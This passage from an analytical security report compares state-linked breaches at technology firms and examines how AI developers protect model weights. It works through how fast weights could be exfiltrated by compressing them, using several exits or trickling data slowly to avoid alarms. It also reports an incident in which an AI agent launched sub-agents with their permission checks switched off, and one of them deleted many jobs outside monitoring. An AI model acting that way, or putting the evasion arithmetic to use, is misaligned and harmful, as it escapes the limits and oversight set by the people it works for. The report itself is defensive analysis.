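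The group's reported move into the virtual machines may explain how it got further. Anyone who controls the software that manages virtual machines can usually copy or open any of them, even if firewall rules stop the machines from connecting to each other. If F5 ran office and development machines under the same management software, the group could have bypassed the network barriers between them. No public account establishes that F5 ran them this way.

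### Has anyone used the stolen material?

In October 2025 F5 said it knew of no attacks using the undisclosed flaws. It also said it knew of no undisclosed flaw that was critical or would let an attacker run their own code on a device.

That second assurance now looks weaker. That October, F5 also disclosed CVE-2025-53521, a flaw it believed could only put a device out of service. The following March, NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026) warned that the flaw allowed attackers to run code and that attackers were reportedly exploiting it. F5 may have been honest in October but underestimated what the group had learned.

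Beazley Security (2026) concluded that attackers "appear to have used the stolen data" to develop such attacks. This is plausible, because F5 disclosed the flaw along with others that the breach had exposed. But the fix had been public for five months by then, and attackers can often find a flaw by comparing a program before and after the fix, so they might not have needed F5's internal records.

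In September 2026, *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM* (Constantin, 2026) reported that attackers had exploited another critical flaw in the same part of BIG-IP before F5 could fix it. More than 15,000 installations were potentially at risk. The source code would have made such a flaw easier to find, but people also find such flaws without it, so this attack is not evidence that anyone used the stolen code.

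Advances in artificial intelligence since the breach have made the stolen code more useful to the group that took it. F5 began searching its own code with AI models in autumn 2025 and at first got a very high rate of false alarms. By June 2026 it reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could find real vulnerabilities, demonstrate how to exploit them and help engineers fix them. The group can also search its copy, with far better tools than it had when it stole the code. F5 now has to find the remaining flaws before the group does, and its customers have to install the fixes.

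However, F5 found that the models sometimes work exceptionally well on compiled programs. Customers receive BIG-IP in compiled form, so a state can get a copy without breaking into F5. If models get good enough at reading compiled programs, the source code will matter less, though the thieves would still have had the list of known flaws.

### Why development systems are hard to isolate

F5 has tens of millions of lines of code, in languages ranging from Python to low-level code for specialised chips. Before each release, engineers test the software on every combination of F5's operating systems that customers use, and each combination needs its own test environment. Many people therefore have to read, change and run the code all day.

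This makes the usual protections for production hard to apply. The payroll company can have a reviewer approve every visit to its live servers because only a few administrators visit, for a few hours at a time. If all its programmers needed approval every morning to open the code, reviewers would soon approve requests without reading them.

Programmers also keep copies of the code on their own computers. With Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to code, each copy normally includes the full repository and its history. An intruder can therefore steal the code from a laptop even if the central server is behind a strict firewall. Cloudflare's intruder instead used stolen credentials to get into the source repository from outside.

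Development work also depends on outside material and services. Programmers download other people's components, read documentation on the web and install new tools, any of which could carry malware. F5's scanning system accepts new AI models from any provider and uses them to scan F5's code continuously. This helps F5 find flaws, but it also gives another system access to the code. If a model runs on its provider's computers, the code has to leave F5's network.

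Many companies now keep their code on outside hosting services such as GitHub, so an attacker with a valid login may never have to enter the company's own systems. *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed such a breach in October 2026, some weeks after discovering it. Hackers had used stolen credentials to take source code from Meta's GitHub repositories, along with personal data of about 1,500 people.

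A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Хакери викрали код Meta та дані 1500 людей через GitHub* (2026), adds that the credentials belonged to one employee. Meta said the hackers had not broken into its internal systems, but that did little to protect code stored elsewhere. Its policy prohibited storing personal data on GitHub, but staff had put some there by mistake. Meta also had to replace secrets it found in the repositories.

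The breach at the German software company SAP may be more serious, because the attackers reportedly changed code as well as copying it. Der Spiegel reported that hackers had stolen employees' tokens and used them to enter SAP's development environment on GitHub (cited in Antoniuk, 2026, *Software giant SAP confirms cyber incident amid reports of source code breach*). SAP confirmed an incident and said it had found no evidence of access to customers' business data. As of 4 December 2026, it had not confirmed the token theft or the code changes (Rojas, 2026, *SAP confirms security incident after reports hackers stole employee tokens*).

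Nobody has publicly attributed either breach to a state, so this report leaves both out of its comparison of state cases. Meta has not named its attackers, and *SAP investigates suspected attack impacting source code* (Jones, 2026) describes SAP's as unknown. Attacks of this kind don't require a state's resources. In November 2026, *Hackers Use 4,837 Stolen GitHub Accounts to Target 61,764 Repositories* (Ahmed, 2026) described a single campaign that used thousands of developers' accounts to look for more credentials, cloud keys and tokens.

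Companies can reduce the damage without cutting programmers off from their work. They can give each programmer access only to the repositories they need, accept tokens only from approved machines, and raise an alert when an account downloads far more code than usual. An intruder on a programmer's computer could still copy whatever that programmer can open, but would get less of the code.

The list of unfixed flaws should be easier to isolate than the source code, because it is much smaller and only the people fixing a flaw need its details. F5 now says that when an AI model finds a critical vulnerability, handling the information "becomes a security operation in its own right". The company has not said whether it keeps that information on a separate system.

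## The cases compared

Sixteen intrusions linked to states, from Google in 2009 to an Indian IT company in 2026, give 35 outcomes for source code, keys, build systems and live services. Isolation held in nine of these and failed in six. Another six involved no real isolation to test, and there is too little evidence to judge the remaining 14.

Each row groups assets at one firm that had the same outcome. In the last column, "outside" means a published investigation by outsiders, "company and firm" means the company's account backed by a named security firm, and "company" means the company's account alone. The table leaves out mailboxes, staff directories and test systems, and also firms, such as Adobe, about which almost nothing is public.

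| Firm and year | Suspected state | Asset | Separation | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | China | Source code | Reachable from developers' computers | Not separated | Press |
| Google, 2009 | China | Keys; live mail service | Not described | Not determined | Company |
| Akamai, 2009 | China | Live services | None | Not separated | Company |
| RSA, 2011 | China | Keys (token seeds) | Not described | Not determined | Company |
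| DigiNotar, 2011 | Iran (weak) | Live certificate servers; active keys | Inner network segment, HSM | Crossed | Outside |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Iran (weak) | Key for CCV | HSM, with its smartcard in a vault | Held | Outside |
| TeamViewer, 2014–16 | China | Source code | Not described | Not determined | Company |
| SolarWinds, 2019–20 | Russia | Source code; build system | Disputed | Not determined | Company and firm |
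| Microsoft, 2020–21 | Russia | Source code | Open to staff by choice | Not separated | Company |
| Microsoft, 2020–21 | Russia | Live services | Separate accounts and workstations | Held | Company |
| Trading Technologies, by 2022 | North Korea | Build system | Not described | Not determined | 3CX's outside firm |
| 3CX, 2022–23 | North Korea | Build system | None known | Not separated (probably) | Company and firm |
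| Microsoft, 2023 | China | Signing key | Isolated production | Not determined | Outside |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | Unnamed | Source code | Staff logins | Not separated | Company and firm |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | Unnamed | Live app marketplace | Separate cloud environment | Crossed | Company and firm |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | Unnamed | Live global network; keys; build system | Firewall rules, access controls, hardware keys | Held | Company and firm |
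| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Russia | Source code | Staff logins | Not separated (probably) | Company |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Russia | Keys and passwords | Copied into email | Leaked | Company |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Russia | Live customer services | Separate accounts and workstations | Held | Company |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Russia | Build and other internal production systems | Not described | Not determined | Company |
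| TeamViewer, 2024 | Russia | Live services | Separate servers, networks and accounts | Held | Company and firm |
| TeamViewer, 2024 | Russia | Source code | Not described | Not determined | Company and firm |
| Safe, 2025 | North Korea | Live services | Cloud account with multi-factor login | Crossed | Company and firm |
| Bybit, 2025 | North Korea | Wallet keys | Three signers with separate keys | Crossed | Company and firm |
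| F5, 2025 | China | BIG-IP source code; keys; build system | Not described | Not determined | Company, partly with firms |
| F5, 2025 | China | NGINX source code; live services | Not described | Held | Company |
| Indian IT company, 2026 | North Korea | Live services | Not described | Not determined | Press |

Counted by asset, the outcomes are:

| Asset | Held | Crossed | Leaked | Not separated | Not determined |
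|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Keys | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Build systems | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Live services | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 14 |

Live services fared best and source code worst. Intruders reached source code in seven of the nine cases, although the accounts of Google and SolarWinds do not prove that they did. The result for source code is the more reliable of the two, because reclassifying the doubtful cases hardly changes it. The doubt is mostly about whether a barrier protected the code, not whether the code was stolen.

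The result for live services depends on how much one trusts the companies. No named outside firm supports three of the five "held" labels, two for Microsoft and one for F5. If those three were wrong, and Google's mail service and the Indian company's systems had also failed, only Cloudflare's network and TeamViewer's services would have held. That would be no better than the result for source code if its doubtful cases were counted as having held.

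Keys fall in between, with intruders taking or using them in at least five of nine cases. Those five include RSA's seeds and Microsoft's signing key, which intruders obtained by an unknown route. At DigiNotar and Bybit, also among the five, they got signatures without copying the keys. Too few of the build-system cases have clear outcomes to show a pattern.

### New cases from 2026

The last row of the main table comes from The Hacker News' *Jade Sleet Linked to Indian IT Provider Breach* (2026). Jade Sleet is another name for TraderTraitor, the North Korean operation behind the Safe theft. It got into the company through the MacBook of a DevOps engineer, whose job typically includes releasing software and running live systems. The laptop had two backdoors, but these do not show that the group reached live systems. If the group did reach them, the case would be a lot like the Safe theft.

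A break-in at a Russian software developer is harder to classify. The Hacker News' *BO Team Exploits Log4Shell in VMware vCenter, Compromises Russian Firm's Code-Signing Server* (2026) reports that a group called BO Team took over the developer's build and code-signing servers, though nobody has confirmed that the group released malicious software. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Supply chain attack* (2026) calls BO Team an APT group, a term for skilled, persistent attackers who may or may not work for a state. The case is not counted here because the group's ties to any government are unclear. Counting it would add another build system that failed to keep intruders out.

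Neither case strengthens the evidence that isolation works. But successful defenses rarely make the news, so a search for recent cases will mostly turn up failures.

### Why separation failed

There are twelve failures, counting the six cases with no real separation: the source code at Google, at Cloudflare and twice at Microsoft, the build systems at 3CX, and Akamai's systems in general. Stronger isolation would clearly have helped 3CX, where one stolen login led to the build machines, and Akamai, where one administrator account gave access to everything. It is less clear whether it would have protected the source code, because programmers have to be able to open it from their laptops.

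Three failures came from a connection or credential that staff had left in place. Two were at DigiNotar, where the firewall had too many exceptions and staff had left the keys active. Stricter isolation would have protected the servers and the keys, but it would have required more manual work.

Cloudflare's app marketplace was already separate from its other systems. The intruder got in with one of the four credentials that staff had missed, so the weakness was in Cloudflare's record-keeping. Microsoft made a similar mistake in forgetting a test application, but that case is not in the count because the application gave access to mailboxes.

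The secrets in Microsoft's email are the only confirmed example of an asset that had already left the isolated environment, and stronger isolation would not have stopped staff from emailing them. Microsoft's signing key and RSA's seeds, two of the undetermined cases, may be further examples.

At Safe and Bybit, the attackers used staff members' legitimate access. Isolation would have helped at Safe if it had covered the developer's laptop. At Bybit, better protection for the keys would have made no difference, because the signers approved the false transaction.

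On this rough sorting, stronger isolation would probably have prevented five of the twelve failures: both of DigiNotar's and those at 3CX, Akamai and Safe. It could have prevented the four source-code thefts only by hindering programmers' work. The remaining three, at Cloudflare's marketplace, in Microsoft's email and at Bybit, came from how people worked across the boundary.

As far as the public accounts show, the intruders in all five crossings came through something the barrier was built to accept, such as a permitted connection, a valid credential or a request for a signature, rather than breaking the barrier itself. BO Team may be an exception, because it exploited Log4Shell, a software flaw public since 2021, in a program that manages virtual machines. According to the anonymous account of the F5 breach, the intruders there also moved into virtual machines.

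### How disclosure distorts the count

The boundary held in nine (60%) of the fifteen outcomes that involved a real boundary and a clear result. This would be the true success rate only if firms disclosed successes and failures equally often.

The table's nine successes and six failures are consistent with very different true success rates, depending on how often firms disclose each outcome. Suppose that state groups had tested 48 boundaries and 36 had held, a success rate of 75%. If firms disclosed a quarter of the successes and half of the failures, the public would hear of nine successes and six failures. The public would hear of the same numbers if the groups had tested 42 boundaries, 18 had held (43%), and firms disclosed half of the successes and a quarter of the failures.

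In general, if s is the share of reported boundaries that held, a the rate at which firms disclose successes and b the rate at which they disclose failures, then:

true odds of holding = s/(1 − s) × b/a

The known cases include nine successes and six failures, so the observed odds of success, s/(1 − s), are 9/6, or 1.5 to 1. If failures are twice as likely as successes to become public, b/a is 2 and the true odds are 3 to 1, a success rate of 75%. If failures are half as likely to become public, b/a is 0.5 and the true odds are 0.75 to 1, a success rate of about 43%.

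Nobody knows the real value of b/a, and there are reasons to think it could be above or below 1. Failures are harder to hide than intrusions that stop at the mail server, because the outsiders they harm may notice, as the State Department and Bybit did.

American law also makes failures more likely to become public. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that public companies must report the nature, scope, timing and impact of a breach within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A company that keeps an intruder out of production may well decide that the breach is not material and not report it.

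But the deadline runs from the company's own decision that a breach is material, not from its discovery, and the required description need not cover how the company separated its systems. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules*, a compliance website's summary, counts 80 breach filings by 54 companies between December 2023 and early 2025, of which only 26 used the provision for material breaches. According to *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026), five financial trade associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to rescind the rule or narrow it significantly. If the SEC agrees, fewer failures will probably become public.

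Companies that can choose which breaches to disclose have an obvious reason to prefer publicising the ones they contained. TeamViewer kept quiet about hackers who had reached its source code by 2016, but in 2024 it announced an intrusion that it said had stayed within its corporate IT. German rules and public expectations had changed in between, so the difference may not have been entirely the company's choice.

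Operation Aurora suggests how many breach outcomes stay hidden. The Cyber Safety Review Board says the operation targeted more than two dozen companies, and that only Google both confirmed it was a victim and publicly blamed China. The table has outcomes for two of them, Google and Akamai, and Akamai's comes from an account its security chief gave nine years later.

### Failures recorded as successes

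The formula treats every reported success as real. If intruders crossed a boundary and investigators missed it, the table still lists the boundary as "held". This error is much more likely than the opposite one, because companies seldom conclude wrongly that an intruder reached production.

Companies' first accounts also tend to be too optimistic. In six of the 16 intrusions (at RSA, SolarWinds and Cloudflare, and all three at Microsoft), the company later gave a less reassuring account. For example, a version of this table compiled in January 2024 would have marked Microsoft's source code as "held" against Midnight Blizzard, and would have needed correcting seven weeks later.

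Companies can be slow to correct their accounts of breaches even when an official body asks them to. When the Board asked Microsoft about correcting its explanation of the key theft, the company replied that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information. There seems to be no systematic study of how often companies revise such accounts. The 80 filings by 54 companies show that some companies filed more than once, but not whether their accounts changed.

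Five of the nine "held" labels depend mainly on investigators finding no trace of the intruders: those for the live services at TeamViewer, F5 and Microsoft (twice), and for F5's NGINX code. The other four have further evidence from the intruders' failed attempts and a long search at Cloudflare, and from the smartcard in the vault at DigiNotar.

If all five of the weaker labels were wrong in the scenario where only 18 of 42 boundaries seemed to hold, ten of those 18 would be hidden failures, and the true success rate would be 8 in 42, or 19%. The same table is therefore compatible with a success rate of 19% or 75%, and more extreme disclosure rates would widen the range.

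Assuming hidden failures on this scale is extreme, but breaches can go undetected for years. *Bulgaria Discovers Massive Government Breach After Five Years of Undetected Spying* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an unknown attacker stole 130 gigabytes of Bulgarian government files. Nobody has said that a technology firm was involved, so this breach is not one of the cases here, but any tally of government breaches would have missed it for five years. Such omissions are also unlikely to be random, because the groups best able to cross a boundary are probably the best at removing the evidence.

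### Who investigates now

Only four of the 35 outcomes rest on a published outside investigation. Three are from DigiNotar, and the fourth concerns Microsoft's signing key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the key theft, no longer exists. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes it as an advisory panel loosely modelled on the agency that investigates American plane crashes. The board's report on Microsoft was its third since 2022.

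In January 2025, the Trump administration removed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes a Department of Homeland Security memo that gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources". SC Media's *Trump's disbanding of Cyber Safety Review Board draws ire* reports that the removals halted the Board's inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had broken into American telecommunications companies. In May, senators asked the department to re-establish the Board, according to Senator Warner's office (2025).

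By late 2026, members of Congress were proposing replacements. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Ed Markey for a five-member board that could subpoena witnesses and would also examine near misses. Markey argued that the public cannot rely on "companies with little incentive to disclose their failures". Studying near misses would help correct the count, because the board could record boundaries that held as well as those that failed.

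However, the reviews in Markey's bill are for attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. Most of the intrusions in the table would not qualify, since people carried them out against private companies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported on a separate proposal in November.

Without such a board, the evidence on new breaches will come mostly from firms the victims hire, as it did for Safe and F5 in 2025. Bybit's own investigators could check Safe's account, but F5's customers had no comparable way to check F5's.

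## How AI developers isolate model weights

The model weights that AI developers have to protect are much larger than a signing key, and a server must load them into the memory of its AI chips to answer a question. A developer with many customers therefore keeps copies on many servers, often in data centres that belong to other companies. It can't lock the weights in a vault, as DigiNotar did with one of its smartcards, because nobody could then use the model.

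### The parts of a dedicated environment

If the payroll company pays an AI developer for a model to answer its customers' questions, it sends in each question and gets back a written answer, but never receives the weights. A hardware security module protects a key in much the same way, by using it without releasing it, but a large model is billions of times bigger than a key.

This narrow interface lets the developer stop misuse, though it doesn't prevent it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an example from April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a login key for Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key also worked for Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors had not taken any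 weights, but if they had, Anthropic could not have stopped them from running the model.

Outsiders can also use distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training their own model to imitate it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's document, Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the attacker's model noticeably better at high-risk tasks. Isolating the weights does not prevent distillation, though the attacker gets only an imitation of the model rather than a copy.

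The developer's researchers need to do more than query the models, since they also train them, change them and examine how they work. They can do much of this without reading the weight files directly, by submitting a program that runs inside the isolated environment and returns only its results. For the rare jobs that require direct access to the files, the developer can require approval from two people, so that a single stolen account or dishonest employee is not enough to gain access. The second person has to understand the request and use a different machine, because an intruder who controls a shared laptop may be able to give both approvals.

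Encryption on disk protects the weights until a server loads them. The server then normally decrypts them into memory, where anyone who controls the machine can copy them. Confidential computing, which Microsoft now uses for its signing machines, keeps the memory encrypted too. The server gets the decryption key only after it proves it is running approved software. This is especially useful in a data centre the developer doesn't own, because the owner's administrators can run the machine but can't read the model. Confidential computing doesn't help if a flaw in the approved software lets an intruder make it send the weights out.

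Every extra copy of the weights is another place to steal them from, so developers also try to limit the number of copies and track where each one is. Copies for research are easier to reduce than copies for customers, because serving more customers takes more machines.

### How long it takes to copy a model

An egress limit makes use of the one advantage that weights have over keys, which is their size. The time a thief needs is still the size divided by the transfer rate, but compression and extra exits shorten it:

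time = size ÷ (compression × exits × rate)

Here, compression is how many times smaller the thief can make the weights, exits is the number of separate connections the thief can use, and rate is the limit on each connection.

An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave an environment, can slow the theft of model weights but is almost useless for protecting a key store. If the weights fill one terabyte and the environment can send out at most 10 megabits a second, copying them through one exit without compression takes just over nine days. That could give the developer more than a week to notice the theft. A 2,048-bit signing key would leave through the same connection in about 0.2 milliseconds.

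That week can shrink quickly:

| What the thief does | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|
| Uses one exit at the full 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |
| Compresses the weights to a quarter of their size | 2.3 days |
| Uses ten exits, each at the full rate | 22 hours |
| Compresses the weights and uses ten exits | 5.6 hours |
| Uses one exit at 1% of the limit, to avoid notice | 2.5 years |
| Uses one exit at 1% of the limit, with compression | 7.6 months |

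A thief could realistically compress the weights to a quarter of their size by rounding each one from 16 bits to 4, as people already do to run freely available models on small computers. The rounded model usually performs a little worse, which a thief might accept.

The last two rows matter if the intruder can stay a long time. According to the anonymous account of the F5 breach, the intruders were inside from late 2023 until August 2025. In that time, an intruder sending compressed weights at 1% of the limit could have copied the whole model more than twice. An alarm triggered only by sudden bursts of traffic would probably miss this. The developer would also have to add up what each machine sends over several months, or check that the outgoing data is what it appears to be.

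A busy service also can't run on 10 megabits a second. If it sends out a million answers a minute, each 2,000 characters long, the answers alone take up about 267 megabits a second. An intruder who could use all of that capacity could copy a terabyte in just over eight hours. The developer could limit each server separately, since one server sends out only a small share of the answers, but an intruder could then copy data faster by taking over more servers. A tight limit is easier to apply to a research environment, where most results are small.

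Developers also have legitimate reasons to move weights quickly, such as opening a new data centre. They need either a fast connection that is exempt from the limit or a way to carry the files on disks. A one-terabyte disk fits in a pocket. The exemption needs at least as much protection as the weights, because an intruder can use it to take them.

### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for this kind of protection comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five security levels, and each is defined by the attackers it should be able to stop, rather than by a list of products to install. The first two cover amateurs and ordinary opportunistic criminals. The other three assume much larger attacks:

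| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority the state places on stealing the model. An agency that attacks hundreds of companies a year can spend only a limited amount on each. If its government is willing to spend a billion dollars to get one model, the agency can bribe employees, tamper with hardware before delivery and stockpile software flaws that nobody else knows about.

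RAND advises developers to start by moving all copies of the weights onto a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and making the interfaces to the model harder to misuse. It also recommends confidential computing. A developer could do much of this on ordinary cloud servers still connected to the internet.

Stopping the most capable states requires a different kind of isolation, for which RAND proposes physical limits on bandwidth, special hardware that runs a model without ever releasing its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research. A physical limit could be a slow cable, because an intruder with administrator rights can change a software setting but can't make the cable carry more data. The special hardware would protect weights the way a hardware security module protects cryptographic keys, but it would have to work at the speed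 and scale of a large AI service. These measures take years to develop, so a developer will be too late if it starts only once it has a model worth spending a billion dollars to steal.

### Standards since 2024

Later standards add further guidance on what developers should write down and publish. In August 2025, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, released an example safety framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, each developer should state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, and keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights. The register is a modest requirement but a relevant one, because Cloudflare and Microsoft both suffered breaches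 through credentials or applications they had lost track of.

Anthropic's policy has moved away from fixed requirements. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that older versions defined capability levels and the security a model would need at each. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July is instead built around industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with provision for outside review. Outsiders can learn more from these reports than from a promise to meet a standard, but reporting a weakness doesn't oblige the company to fix it before training the next model.

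### What Anthropic says it does

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. As *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises it, the appendix on weight security lists ten controls. Several of them make it harder to use a stolen login:

- Staff log in with hardware security keys, from devices that Anthropic has authorised.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
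- The cloud rejects privileged operations that come from unapproved network locations.

Safe{Wallet} limited sessions to 12 hours, but the intruders used a stolen session from their own computer within that limit. Anthropic's rule on locations should block that kind of access.

Two people also have to approve access to the weights themselves, the company restricts where in the cloud it stores them, and egress limits slow any copying. Segmentation separates parts of the network, and binary allowlisting lets machines run only approved programs. The tenth control is central monitoring for unusual behaviour.

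As published, this is close to the environment described above. But Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't identify the six, so an outsider can't tell whether the egress limits cover every exit or whether some staff can skip the second approval. The company has a good reason not to publish its weak points, but DigiNotar's network also looked well designed until investigators read the exceptions in its firewall rules.

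Another incident in the risk report shows how such exceptions can arise. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the extra agents, and the company found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

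Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented this. But its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee and every use of AI on sensitive clusters. As agents take over more research, they will need access to the same machines as researchers. A developer that isolates its weights from people will then have to isolate the weights from its agents too.

### Which attackers Anthropic leaves out

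Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, after its own scale of AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic designed it to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the August document describes sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using novel chains of zero-days, as "out of scope". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a chain combines several to get through successive layers of defence. Anthropic adds that no developer of advanced AI, including itself, meets that bar today, and that it is investing heavily to do so.

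The wording doesn't make clear whether it covers a state group that tricks an employee into running a malicious program, as the North Korean group did at Safe. Such an attack needs no new flaw, so the exclusion doesn't obviously apply, but the group isn't a criminal gang, a hacktivist or a corporate spy either. Controls that stop a skilled criminal gang would presumably also stop a state group using the same methods, at least for a while, though a state has the resources to keep trying.

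Anthropic also expects protecting its model weights to get harder, for three reasons. It is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with weaker security than others, which gives attackers more targets. AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. And as Anthropic blocks other ways to misuse its models, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

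### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI said in 2024 that its research environment allows outgoing traffic only to approved internet addresses. An intruder can't send the weights straight to their own server, however slowly, but may be able to relay them through an approved address, much as DigiNotar's intruder relayed traffic through the company's public web servers. An address list works well with a speed limit, which slows down whatever gets through the approved addresses.

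In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework used RAND's levels. It recommended SL4 for a model that could automate AI research, SL3 for one that could greatly speed it up, and lower levels for most other dangerous capabilities. These recommendations don't show which level the company has reached, but they do indicate which attackers it had in mind, since a model protected to SL2 is not protected against states.

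### The reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has since researched how well the two developers protect themselves, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

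Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, which could not independently verify the report.

Anthropic's objection is fair. An outsider can't see whether a second person approves every request for the weights, or how tight the egress limits are, so the rating may be too low. It could also be too high, if the controls have exceptions that outsiders don't know about. The reviews therefore can't establish whether Anthropic is slightly above or slightly below SL3.

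They are more convincing about state attackers, because Anthropic's own report supports them. Almost four months before the story appeared, Anthropic wrote that it could not stop states with novel chains of flaws, and a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis of the industry, also puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. The evidence about OpenAI is thinner and comes mostly from outsiders.

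Intruders have already entered the corporate systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the same analysis, a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described a break-in at OpenAI by researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India. The following month, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, reported that friendly hackers had entered Anthropic's Slack, its staff chat system, through flaws in other companies' products. If the isolation works, access to staff chat does not give an intruder access to the weights. But people paste passwords into chat as readily as into email, and Midnight Blizzard used passwords found in Microsoft's mailboxes to reach its source code.

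*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both developers have hired people from American intelligence to meet the threat, in OpenAI's case reportedly from the CIA.

Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that to improve their security further, the companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and limit what employees can reach. All of these measures could slow the development of their models, and a developer that adopts them alone may fall behind its competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and should be required to. Rosen also wants the government to give the companies specialist help and classified assessments of the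 threat, because a company planning for SL5 has to defend against methods that only intelligence agencies know about.

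## Whether the breach record carries over to model weights

Rosen's advice that AI developers cut systems off from outside networks assumes that isolation keeps state hackers away from weights. No public case tests this directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

That is weak evidence that weights are safe. The group that stole Microsoft's signing key had to use it on Microsoft's mail service, where the State Department noticed the intrusion. Someone who steals weights can run them on their own computers, where the developer will never see them in use. The Washington Times (2024) reports that a security official at one AI lab was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. The newspaper heard the story second-hand, but the reasoning is poor whoever used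 it, because a state need not publish a model it has stolen.

The best available evidence is therefore what happened to keys, source code and live services.

### The argument for isolation

The argument runs as follows:

1. State intruders usually get in through a company's corporate IT.
2. Separated live services have sometimes stopped them there.
3. A developer can keep its weights in a service of that kind.
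4. Keeping weights there therefore lowers the risk of theft.

The cases mostly support the claim about corporate IT. At least six of the 16 intrusions began with an employee's computer or login: those at Google, RSA, 3CX, Safe and the Indian IT company, and the 2024 one at TeamViewer. But a boundary that blocks access only from the office network would not have stopped three others. DigiNotar's intruder came in through a public web server, Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft through a test account, and F5's intruders reportedly used a device exposed to the internet.

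The Cloudflare breach shows that separated services sometimes stop intruders, because the intruder tried to access several production systems and failed. How often this happens is unknown, since companies don't disclose successes and failures equally.

Evidence from attackers avoids that problem. In 2016 Rob Joyce, who then ran the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave a public talk on how to keep out people like his own staff. Good Morning America reports that he recommended segmenting networks and said, "Well-run networks really do make our job hard." The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense* (2016), guessed that the NSA gave this advice because it believed it could get in anyway. If he was right, segmentation may work against most states but fail against the most capable ones.

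The idea that weights can be kept in a separated service also has good support. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, told AI Frontiers in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that most work at AI labs would not require direct access to the full weights. But developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own computers and laptops, according to Thiergart's talk *Security* (2025).

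The conclusion also depends on what a state does when the boundary stops it. It may bribe or threaten an employee instead. Nevo gave an example in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and the developer is 98% sure of each one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is:

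1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

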